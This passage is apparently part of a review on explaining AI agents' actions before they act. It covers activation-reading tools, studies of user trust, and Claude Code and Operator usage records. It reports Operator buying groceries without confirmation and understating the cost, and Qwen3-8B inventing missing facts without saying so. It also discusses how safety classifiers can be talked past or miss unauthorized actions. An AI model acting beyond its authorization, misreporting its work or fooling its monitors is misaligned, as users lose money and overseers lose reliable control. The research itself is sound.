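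Šekrst and Geld accept that explanatory words can move the rebuilt vector, as "mouse" did, but the score rises only when they move it closer to the original. To find out whether an explanation is true, researchers have to change the state and watch what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for the couplet and recommend checking other findings independently. Šekrst and Geld argue that such checks are least available for hidden goals and deception, where a reading would be most valuable. List order is easier to check because replaying requests with the list reordered would settle the question.

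### Near-misses and causes

Denamganaï also tested how much readers learn from real descriptions. A language model wrote a short, true account of one aspect of a conversation, then altered one or two claims to make up to eight false versions. Another model had to pick the true account after reading only the NLA's description of an activation near the end of the conversation. For Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 0.615, where 1 is perfect. With a description from an unrelated conversation, it scored 0.563, because the wording of the choices gave some of the answers away. The right description therefore closed about 12% of the gap to a perfect score:

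(0.615 − 0.563) / (1 − 0.563) ≈ 0.12.

The figure was about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. Reading the conversation itself closed 92 to 100% of the gap. An activation oracle for Gemma closed 19%, though it was given only a generic request to describe the text, and it read a layer it hadn't been trained on.

The same reader did much better, at 0.857, when the false choices described other conversations. A user could probably learn from such a description that the agent is arranging a delivery, but not whether it is about to book FedEx for $150 or UPS for $100.

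The causes of a model's behavior are even harder to identify. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of unexpected model behaviors and tested their causes by editing prompts. In one case, a model misdescribed the range of a function that returns random numbers. The error almost disappeared when the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

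They then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behavior. Adding the output of activation oracles, NLAs or a third tool that breaks activations into labeled features did not improve its predictions over the transcript alone. The output usually mentioned the cause and the behavior but rarely connected them. The NLA's text explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behavior. A user who wants to know whether a price limit would change the booking needs this link.

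### A misleading hint and a silent fabrication

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) designed tests that resemble real audits, using NLAs for the small model Qwen3-8B. In the hint test, the model saw 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square next to each correct answer, then a final question with the square next to a wrong one. The researchers selected cases where the model answered the final question wrongly. In half of these, it answered correctly once they removed the square, so the hint had misled it. In the other half, it gave the same wrong answer with or without the square. A judge read the NLA's description of the final square and estimated whether the hint had misled the model.

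Scores on this test rose early in training and then stopped improving, and none of the researchers' changes to the method helped much. The researchers suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. But in Denamganaï's similar test with other models, a simple classifier could detect from the activations whether a hint had caused the answer, while the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint. This suggests that the descriptions may omit information the activations contain. The two studies read activations at different points, so both explanations could be right. A builder who already suspects that list order influenced a decision might therefore do better with a classifier for that one question than with a general description.

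The fabrication test used clerical tasks that the model couldn't complete because a tool was broken. Bazzani and Mossing kept the cases where Qwen3-8B reliably invented the missing fact, such as a license status, without disclosing that it had done so. They checked whether descriptions of the invented passage contained signs that it was false, such as "mock license records". The false-positive rate in honest transcripts was about 1%. Results on fabricated transcripts varied so much between training runs that they didn't use this test to compare versions of the NLA.

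NLAs did recover some information that the model couldn't report well from the text. Qwen3-8B was better at guessing an essay writer's native language from the NLA's descriptions than from the essay. Claude Opus 4.8 was far more accurate from the text alone, so this advantage may shrink when the reader is a stronger model.

### Better readings, and too much training

Bazzani and Mossing's improved NLA receives activations from many layers and a weighted combination of activations from earlier tokens. Its training ends with a short round in which a judge rewards true statements and penalizes false ones. These changes raised scores on most of the tests and made statements about the text noticeably more accurate. Rewarding accuracy from the start worked less well because the descriptions became vague. A description such as "The text concerns a delivery" is rarely false, but it is too general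 to help someone decide whether to approve a booking.

Longer training also hurt some results. Two tests measured whether the NLA could reveal which technique the model used to solve a mathematics problem without writing out the steps, and the period in which a book was written. Both scores rose at first and then fell, even as the rebuilt activations kept getting closer to the originals. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the NLA drops information that contributes little to rebuilding the activation. This is practical evidence for the objection that the score compares vectors, since a builder who trained until FVE was highest would have a worse tool for these two tasks than one who stopped earlier.

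### What a module would need before a booking

The most immediate obstacle is computation, because an NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to use one on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Describing every token of one of the 250,000-token inputs that Vineis and colleagues dealt with would take about 125 million tokens.

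Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of readings by averaging activations over windows of up to 256 tokens. Such an input would still need almost 1,000 readings. Wider windows made fabrications easier to find until they extended beyond the invented passage. But they made a secret word harder to find because it showed up mostly at one token. A builder therefore can't choose the right window without knowing what is wrong.

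Using a smaller reader might also reduce the compute needed. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) found that a reader based on a 4-billion-parameter model did better on activations from larger models than readers matched to those models.

A module could instead read only the last ten tokens before the booking, which would take about 5,000 tokens to describe, but the important information may be elsewhere. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' safety tests, sampling 50 tokens per transcript often missed a suspicion that the model had written down.

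The false-alarm rate has to be low because most bookings are fine. Suppose 50 of 10,000 bookings rest on an invented fact, and a module detects half of them with a 1% false-alarm rate. It would raise 25 correct alarms and about 100 false ones. Taking more readings could make this worse. If each reading has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a module that takes 48 readings per booking and stops the agent after any alarm would stop about 38% of bookings without an invented fact.

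The builder also needs access to the activations, which users of hosted Claude and GPT models don't have. Anthropic has released NLAs for several open models, and these may still work after a builder adapts the model to a task. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used existing NLAs on lightly fine-tuned models without retraining the NLAs. The rebuilt activations became noticeably worse only for the largest model.

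None of these studies paused an agent before a consequential action and showed a person a reading of its activations. Denamganaï used language models and reconstructors in place of human readers, and the fabrication test used passages in which the model had already written the false fact. A good first trial would use a courier-booking agent with a planted habit of choosing by list order, because the researchers would know the real reason for each booking. They could show some users the agent's written reasoning, some the activation reading and some both, and see which users noticed the habit before approving the payment.

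## Studies of people who see explanations before an action

An explanation before an action can prevent a mistake only if the person who receives it responds correctly. Researchers have tested this with people who listen to an assistant as it works, edit its plans or judge its answers. The studies don't all measure the same outcome, and an explanation can improve one while making another worse.

### Four outcomes

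| Outcome | In the courier case | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | The user finds the message clear and helpful | Ratings |
| Trust | The user believes the booking will work out | Ratings or a yes-or-no question |
| Correct acceptance or rejection | The user approves a good booking and stops a bad one | People judge a mix of right and wrong actions, and the researchers know which are which |
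| Final task result | The document arrives on time at an acceptable price | Researchers score what happens after the person's replies or edits |

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from accepting or rejecting something, which is behavior. It cites experiments in which explanations made people rely more on AI advice without improving the decisions they made with it. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) recommends evaluating readability, preference, correctness and *calibrated* trust separately. Calibrated trust means trusting a system that is right and distrusting one that is wrong.

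The third outcome matters most to someone about to approve a payment, and a study can measure it only if the system sometimes makes mistakes. A correct rejection can still lead to a bad result, because the user might turn down FedEx and then pick a courier that misses the deadline.

In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), people rated their trust in a plan before they read an explanation of it, but did not accept or reject the plan at that point. Comparing their responses before and after the explanation can therefore show whether it changed their trust, but not whether it changed their decision.

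### Before, after or both

Chen, Liao and Sundar (2024), in *When to Explain?*, studied the timing of explanations with 303 people. Participants used either a biased or an unbiased AI system and saw explanations before use, after use or both. Explanations before use seemed most valuable when the system was biased, while explanations after use worked better when it was unbiased. People who saw both reported better-calibrated trust with either system, although repetition was a concern.

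Builders rarely know in advance whether an agent will be biased in a particular case, so these results support explaining a decision both before and after the agent acts. The courier agent, for example, could explain its choice before paying and repeat the reason on the receipt.

However, Chen, Liao and Sundar measured *perceived* trust calibration, along with understanding, user experience and satisfaction. People who have been misled may still feel that their trust is well placed, so the ratings don't show that anyone caught more errors. An explanation given before someone uses a system also differs from one given after an agent has chosen a courier but before it has paid.

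In *Timing Matters*, Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues write that earlier research shows explanations before an action improve trust and understanding. They say the best moment to give an explanation is still unclear, especially when people are also attending to other things.

### Progress messages in a car

*What Are You Doing?* (Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues, 2026) tested progress messages on 45 employees of a car company. Participants sat in a mock-up car and gave requests to a voice assistant. In half the tasks, they also had to keep a simulated car in its lane. One request was to drive to a contact who had emailed his address, and to add a stop at a fast charger if the battery would drop below 10%.

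One version of the assistant stayed silent while it worked and then gave a full answer. The other gave an update every five seconds. For example, it reported that the battery would fall below 10%, so it was looking for a charger. This gave the driver a reason before the assistant added the charging stop. Both versions took 26 seconds for short tasks and 45 seconds for long ones.

Every participant tried both versions. Kirmayr and colleagues report standardized effects, where 0.2 is conventionally considered small and 0.8 large. With updates, the assistant seemed much faster (1.01) and the experience was better (0.54). Trust rose a little (0.38), and the tasks felt slightly less demanding (−0.26), mainly because people were less frustrated. The gain in trust is uncertain, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 0.60 points on a seven-point scale.

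These all measure satisfaction and trust. The researchers had scripted every response and its timing, so a driver's objection could not have changed the route. The study shows that people like to hear what an agent is doing while they wait, but it can't show whether they would have noticed the wrong address.

In interviews, many participants wanted fewer updates once the assistant had proved reliable. They still wanted it to ask about ambiguous requests, however much they trusted it. Most also wanted checks before actions where a mistake could have serious consequences, such as sending emails. Minor choices, such as where to stop for fast food, did not need discussion.

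*Assistant or Actor?* (2026) studied students who used a general-purpose agent and found that whether an action could be undone mattered more to them than the stakes. It also describes *delegation regret*, which arises when an agent does more than the user authorized. Both findings support Desai and Riedl's proposal that an agent give an explanation before steps it cannot undo, even when little money is involved.

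### Approving a plan that cannot work

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 people an agent that writes a plan and then carries it out in a simulation. One group could only watch, one could edit the plan, one could approve or correct each action, and one could do both. This design separates the value of checking the plan from the value of checking the actions.

Everyone worked through the same six tasks, three with sound plans and three with flawed ones. In the currency task, the user wanted to make two transactions, and the plan put both into one step. The agent left one transaction out because it can perform only one action per step, a rule that a tutorial had explained.

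The table covers the 63 people who could only watch. The trust figures follow from the calibration scores that He and colleagues report.

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Agent got the right result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Sound | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Sound | 87% | 98% |
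| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

People trusted nearly every plan, whether or not it worked. Across all participants and tasks, the correlation between a plan's quality and people's trust in it was only 0.056. All four groups averaged about 0.50 for calibrated trust, the same score they would have gotten by trusting all six plans.

Some of this trust was reasonable. He and colleagues counted anyone who trusted the credit card plan as wrong because the plan was imperfect, but the agent usually paid the bill correctly anyway. The currency plan is a clearer example of misplaced trust, because 89% of the people watching trusted it even though it could not succeed. One participant wrote that they mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

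In the Japan trip, by contrast, the plan was sound, but when the agent carried it out, it usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Even a careful check of the plan would not have revealed this.

Editing the plans raised the success rate for the currency task from zero to between 10 and 13%. But it lowered the rate for the alarm task, where the original plan was correct, from around 90% to between 75 and 82%. The average quality of the plans fell slightly.

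Checking individual actions helped more consistently. On the Japan trip, it raised the success rate from about 6% to 23%, because people could compare a specific itinerary with what the user had asked for. A courier message should therefore name the courier, price and delivery time ("FedEx, $150, before 10:00"), so the user can check it against the 9:00 deadline. A plan to "compare couriers and book a suitable one" leaves out the details the user needs for that check.

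Even so, the final results were similar across the groups. People who could change both the plan and the actions got the right result 56% of the time on average, compared with 54% for those who only watched. The first group also reported a heavier workload. People who edited plans had less confidence in them, but this did not make them better at telling good plans from bad ones.

To correct the agent, people filled in an action by hand 445 times, perhaps partly because the agent sometimes failed to propose a valid one. They wrote feedback 91 times before an action and 163 times after it. They could then run the step again in the simulation, but a user who notices a problem only after paying for a courier may not be able to do that.

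The study doesn't show whether giving reasons would have exposed the flaws, because the plans listed only steps. All three flawed plans were for the tasks that people considered riskier, which makes it hard to separate the effect of risk from the effect of a bad plan. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which made mistakes that current models would often avoid. Fewer mistakes would mean less harm, but users could also have less reason to keep checking for them.

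### Asking why not

A user can ask questions about a plan instead of reading a fixed explanation. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) tested this with 131 people who planned a family's afternoon. There wasn't time for all 19 possible goals, each worth a certain number of points. Participants had 15 minutes to find a combination worth as many points as possible.

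A planning program, not a language model, worked out the answers. It looks for two kinds of sets:

- A *minimal unsolvable subset* is a set of goals that can't all be achieved together, although removing any one of them solves the problem.
- A *minimal correction set* is a set of goals whose removal makes the rest achievable, with nothing removed unnecessarily.

Suppose the user wants a document delivered by 9:00 for less than $90, and only FedEx and UPS can deliver by then. The user can meet either goal alone, since the Postal Service charges $75, but not both. The two goals therefore form a minimal unsolvable subset. Dropping either goal resolves the conflict, so the deadline and the price limit are each a minimal correction set. If the user asks how to stay under $90, the program can show that they would have to accept a later delivery. The user then decides which goal matters more.

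Sixty-five people chose questions from a fixed list and got template answers. The other 66 could type their own questions or click on suggested ones. A language model translated their questions into formal ones for the planner and put the planner's results into ordinary language. Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 of the translations by hand and found 91 correct.

People found the conversational version significantly more helpful for improving their plans. But the conversational group scored an average of 20.8 out of a possible 27 points, compared with 20.5 for the template group, and the difference is not statistically significant. About one in seven people in each group found the best combination.

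In the conversational group, people who asked more questions scored higher (a correlation of 0.33), while the template group showed no such relationship. Fouilhé and colleagues take this as a sign that conversation helps people who use it. The correlation may also arise because more motivated people both ask more questions and plan better.

The study had no group without explanations, because earlier research had found that explaining conflicts between goals worked better than explaining nothing. Its result therefore concerns only the form of the explanation. Once the planner has found the real conflict, conversation makes the answer more pleasant but does not clearly lead to a better plan. A builder with limited time should get the underlying comparison right before working on the conversation.

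### What people find readable

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked 100 people to rate reasoning about questions such as which of several events happened at the same time. Each person saw five examples of one of four kinds of text: raw traces from DeepSeek R1, summaries of those traces by GPT-4o-mini, explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote afterward, or short, correct derivations generated by a program.

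The raw traces scored lowest on every measure of readability, averaging 3.4 out of 5. Summaries and later explanations mostly scored between 4.2 and 4.6, and the program's derivations scored highest. People also found raw traces the most mentally demanding to read, rating them 4.65, compared with 2.87 for summaries.

These ratings support shortening a trace before showing it to a user. Text that is hard for people to read can still be useful for training a model. When the researchers trained four small models on the different kinds of text, raw traces gave the highest accuracy for three of them.

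One of the ratings, called "faithfulness", covers whether the reasoning had gaps and fitted the facts in the question. Readers can't tell from those qualities whether the text reflects how the model reached its answer. Agreement among readers isn't strong evidence of this either. In the test by Levy and colleagues described earlier, even on questions where participants largely agreed, the majority correctly identified the influential sentence only 42% of the time.

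The ratings also don't show whether readable text helps people catch mistakes, because the summaries and explanations came only from traces that had led to correct answers.

### Arguments for and against

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, deliberately included wrong answers. They showed high school graduates difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Most of the graduates could follow the problems but not solve them. Each person saw eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

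The study had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw either the raw trace, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments for and against the answer. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments. The last column shows how often people found the text helped them understand how the AI reached its answer.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Found it helpful |
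|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | n/a |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

The one-sided argument was the most popular explanation, but it also led people to accept wrong answers most often. It made them think they understood how R1 had reached its answer, although another model had written the argument. Satisfaction was therefore a poor guide to whether an explanation helped people make the right decision.

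Palod and colleagues define *false trust* as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw only the answer, and between 40.9% and 43.9% in the other four groups. Palod and colleagues nevertheless conclude that traces and one-sided arguments increased false trust. They attribute the answer-only group's high figure to participants' limited knowledge of the subject matter, but all five groups had that limitation.

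The raw trace did better than the paper's conclusion suggests. Compared with seeing only the answer, seeing the trace led people to accept many more right answers and about the same number of wrong ones, and their overall accuracy of 60.4% tied for the highest. People who saw the arguments for and against were equally accurate, but they accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than with the answer alone. Accepting fewer wrong answers matters most before a payment that can't be reversed, because approving a mistake does more harm than checking a good booking twice.

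These differences are uncertain because each acceptance rate is based on only about 100 judgments. People accepted wrong answers 7 percentage points less often when they saw arguments on both sides than when they saw no explanation, but the margin of error for that difference is about 14 points. The result is a good reason to test two-sided explanations on agents' actions, but it doesn't prove that they work.

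People judged R1's answers more accurately when they found the trace unhelpful. They accepted 36% of those answers and judged correctly 67% of the time, compared with 87% and 56% when they found the trace helpful. R1's reasoning may have been more confusing when its answer was wrong. If so, a summary that makes confused reasoning read smoothly would remove a warning sign.

For the courier agent, a two-sided message might read: "FedEx is the fastest option I found, and you set no price limit. But its quote says before 10:00, and I haven't checked whether UPS can still collect today." The module needs access to the unfavorable facts to write such a message. If a commission never appeared in the trace, it would probably be missing from the argument against the booking too.

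### Reasons that displace what people know

The user may also know something that the agent doesn't, such as that the recipient's office opens late on Fridays, and an explanation before an action is supposed to draw out this knowledge. But *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) found that seeing an AI's reasoning made people trust it more and use less of the knowledge that only they had.

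The reasoning people read in that study was a model's rewrite of long traces from Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the longer version, the model had to give three reasons supporting a decision already made, in the first person, as if it were still working the problem out. The finding therefore applies most directly to modules that turn traces into a persuasive story, and a more balanced text might do less harm.

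One remedy is for the module to ask the user about deadlines, prices and anything unusual before it reveals the agent's choice. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites evidence that making people think before they accept advice may reduce overreliance, though it takes more effort. Access to sources may also help people spot wrong answers. For example, a link to FedEx's quote would let the user check the delivery time. But citations can increase trust even when they give weak support, so a link that nobody opens could increase overreliance.

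The tone of the reasoning may matter too. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) varied the correctness and tone of chains of thought to test whether people's trust depends on the quality of the reasoning or on how confidently it is written. Such a test also has to record whether people act on the answer, because the trust they report can differ from what they do.

### Half the answers wrong, for twenty minutes

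Palod and colleagues made half the answers wrong to imitate an unreliable AI. With a nearly perfect one, false trust would be rare and every explanation would seem to work well. A working courier agent would be right far more than half the time, and this changes the trade-off. Suppose 50 of 1,000 bookings are bad and users accept and reject them at the rates in the study:

| Explanation | Bad bookings approved | Good bookings refused |
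|---|---|---|
| Argument for | 29 | 247 |
| Arguments for and against | 23 | 307 |

With the two-sided version, users refuse six more bad bookings but also 60 more good ones. That could be worthwhile for large transfers and absurd for parcels. Real users who refused a quarter or a third of good bookings would learn that the agent is usually right and start approving more of everything, including the bad bookings. A session of about 20 minutes is too short to show how much more they would approve.

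Participants in laboratory studies also spend unusual amounts of time and attention on their tasks. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 employees of a large technology company had about five minutes per task to check a web-browsing agent's work. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), 13 people from an industry research lab revised an agent's plans in sessions of 70 to 171 minutes. That study measured final results such as task success and plan completeness, but its participants knew language models well and said they usually check the models' output, so they may catch errors that an ordinary user would miss.

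Some researchers simulate long-term use in a short session. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), people read simulated logs of a week with an assistant and rated their trust at days 2, 4 and 7. In one log, the assistant repeatedly acted without the required approval. Its work was correct throughout, so researchers can separate annoyance at being bypassed from disappointment with the result. But reading a week's log takes only minutes, and the readers have not approved the same kind of request 50 times or dealt with the consequences of a mistake.

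Participants in Kirmayr and colleagues' study predicted that they would want shorter messages as their trust grew. This is plausible, but they had used the assistant for about an hour, and it never failed. *Assistant or Actor?* calls for longer studies to see whether delegation regret fades with experience, and for studies that compare different levels of confirmation prompts. A study of explanations could follow the same design for several months, with a few harmless errors planted among real requests, and record how many of those errors users still catch at the end.

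## Records from agents in everyday use

Several commercial agents already pause before acting to tell the user what they are about to do. Records from these products show how people respond when their own files and money are at risk.

### What users see before an action

Some coding agents offer a plan before they edit code. In Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, the user can switch on *plan mode*. The agent then reads files and runs commands to explore the project and writes a plan, but normally can't edit the code until the user approves. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the user can approve the plan and let the agent proceed, approve it but check each edit, or choose "No, keep planning" and tell the agent what to change. They can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it.

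xAI's *Plan Mode* describes a similar step in xAI's coding agent. xAI recommends it for unclear requirements and high-impact changes, and advises users to skip it for obvious bug fixes.

A plan is the closest available format to what Desai and Riedl propose, because the user can correct it in words before the agent changes anything. Some models write short notes before a tool call, and these can include a reason, but the agent doesn't wait for a reply.

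A permission prompt pauses the agent until the user answers, but it covers only one action. In its Manual mode, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. OpenAI's Operator, which used a web browser on the user's behalf, asked for similar confirmations. In a sample from OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), Operator says it has selected every email under a certain label and is about to delete them, then asks whether to proceed. It gives no reason, but the user had asked for the deletion.

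### Eggs for $31.43

The Operator purchase mentioned earlier went through without confirmation. The AI Incident Database dates it to February 7, 2025, about two weeks after OpenAI published the system card. Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist, had asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), he describes logging Operator in to grocery delivery services, which also gave it access to his saved credit cards. Operator found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order, then switched to Instacart. Fowler walked away from his computer and learned about the purchase from his credit card app.

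The eggs cost $13.19, and delivery, a tip and other fees added $18.24, for a total of $31.43. Operator reported the purchase only afterward and gave the total as $19.68. If it had asked first, it might have understated the price by almost $12. Asking would still have helped, because Fowler wanted only a search.

OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. OpenAI's own tests had shown that this could happen. On 607 tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in an average of 92% of the cases that called for it, so it skipped about one in 12. OpenAI also estimated that confirmations cut the risk from the model's mistakes by about 90%. The two figures are so close that OpenAI seems to have assumed users catch nearly every mistake Operator asks them about.

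Later models mostly asked for confirmation more often. For the next version of Operator, OpenAI (2025) reported a confirmation rate of 94% overall and 100% for financial transactions in the test set. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 for financial transactions and 0.93 for general confirmations. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take harmful actions such as unauthorized transactions. The confirmation scores measure how reliably an agent asks, but not whether its question includes the right price or a reason.

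### How often users say yes

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put approvals at 93%.

Anthropic published the newer figures to explain why Claude Code would stop asking users for approval by default. In *auto mode*, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic first made this mode the default on most individual and team plans. According to the latest version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it is now the default for all interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor.

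Many users had already turned prompts off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Nearly all of these users had rules broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. The 97% therefore covers only the prompts that users still received.

A high approval rate doesn't prove people have stopped reading. Suppose 20 of 10,000 prompts are dangerous. A careful user might reject all 20 and 280 others for ordinary reasons, such as a badly named file, while a careless user might reject 3 of the 20 and 297 others. Both would approve 97% of prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but it takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex. Telling the two users apart requires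 prompts with known right answers.

### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous.

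Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, caught the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The full breakdown follows from the figures Anthropic gives:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester caught it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

Having a tester check everything as well as the classifier would have stopped only six more commands.

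The 95% confidence interval is about 12% to 16%, so chance can't explain a result this low, but the artificial setting might. Testers had no code of their own to lose, so real users may be more careful. But the testers also knew they were in an evaluation, which usually makes people more attentive.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They could have begun approving out of habit as they learned that the answer is almost always yes. The drop could also arise because people who approve quickly get through more prompts. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared.

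Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or for auto mode in this study. In March, it had tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and the classifier blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions. The classifier has changed since then, but it probably didn't reach 89% by blocking nearly everything.

Most people in the experiment missed a dangerous command in a permission prompt. The experiment also didn't compare different explanations, so it doesn't show whether a sentence about the command's purpose or consequences would have made them stop.

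### Why users reject more plans than prompts

Anthropic interprets the gap between 3% and 39% as a sign that users scrutinize plans more. This is plausible because a plan usually arrives when the user is thinking about what they want, while prompts interrupt the work dozens of times. But people in the laboratory study by He and colleagues trusted nearly every plan, including ones that could not work. The 39% rejection rate also doesn't measure whether users rejected the right plans.

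Plans also leave more to disagree about. Suppose a plan contains 16 separate decisions, and the user has the same 3% chance of objecting to each as to a permission prompt. They would then reject

1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39%

of plans without reading any more carefully. Real decisions aren't independent, but the example shows that the whole gap could come from how much a plan covers. People may also choose plan mode for tasks that are unclear to begin with, as xAI advises for its own agent. And if Anthropic counts "No, keep planning" as a rejection, a user who likes the plan but wants one more test added has rejected it.

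The remaining possibility is that most prompts are for harmless actions, which users have no reason to reject. Records from auto mode are consistent with this. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, the classifier blocked at least one action in only about 10% of sessions.

All three explanations could be partly true. The test with planted commands shows that people can be careless with prompts, but it has no counterpart for plans. Four kinds of data would help to separate them:

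- **The same error in both formats.** Researchers could plant a dangerous step in a plan for some users and in a permission prompt for others. If people read plans with more care, they should catch it more often there.
- **Plans with only one step.** If users reject these about as rarely as prompts, the number of decisions in a plan explains most of the gap.
- **Independent ratings of real prompts.** Engineers could rate a random sample for risk without knowing how the user replied. Anthropic could then report separate approval rates for harmless and harmful actions.
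- **What users write when they reject a plan.** "You misread the request" suggests that they caught a mistake, while "use a different library" may be a matter of taste.

Reading time would be useful too, although a long pause may only mean that the user went to get coffee.

### Approval without the reason

Usage records can show how large numbers of people behave, including how often they approve, whether they reply differently to plans and prompts, and how many turn the questions off. But an explanation's faithfulness can't be checked from these records alone. If the courier agent gave a false reason for picking FedEx, the log would contain that reason and the user's approval, with no sign that the reason was false.

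The records also can't show that the explanation caused the user's choice. Someone may approve a booking because the price looks fine, or because they approve everything. To find out, a company would have to randomly assign users to see different explanations and compare their replies.

The same problem affects Anthropic's comparison of harm in real sessions. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to data use. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. These are shares of flagged sessions, so the rates among all sessions could be very different. Users also chose their own mode, and Anthropic's documentation recommends Manual mode for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, so manual sessions may have offered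 more chances to do damage.

Anthropic had a product change to justify, and it promotes auto mode as a way to leave its models running for hours. It doesn't report how many users, prompts or plans the 97% and the 39% are based on, so outsiders can't check either figure. The test with paid testers is stronger evidence because Anthropic describes its design and gives the counts. But in March Anthropic had called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action, and it still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

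### A reviewer that never reads the explanation

As Anthropic described it in March, the classifier in auto mode receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the results its tools return. Anthropic was concerned that the agent could talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by writing that the user had implicitly approved the action.

In tests, adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. Anthropic reports the two additions together, so the drop can't be attributed to the agent's explanations alone. When the classifier saw neither of these nor the user's messages, it missed even fewer unauthorized actions, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

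The March version let through 17% of 52 such actions from real sessions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history, and asking the user could settle this.

A courier booking would probably pass this kind of review. Anthropic designed the classifier to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. A payment might count as irreversible, but the user asked for an urgent delivery, and $150 is a believable price for one. A cheaper UPS option would not be grounds for blocking the booking. The user would never read the agent's reason, so they would have no chance to set a price limit.

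Claude Code users can keep the chance to review actions beforehand by starting in plan mode or by writing an *ask rule* for a particular tool, such as one that makes payments. No mode automatically approves a tool that matches such a rule. The user has to decide in advance which actions should require approval, and each added rule brings back some of the prompts that people learned to click through.
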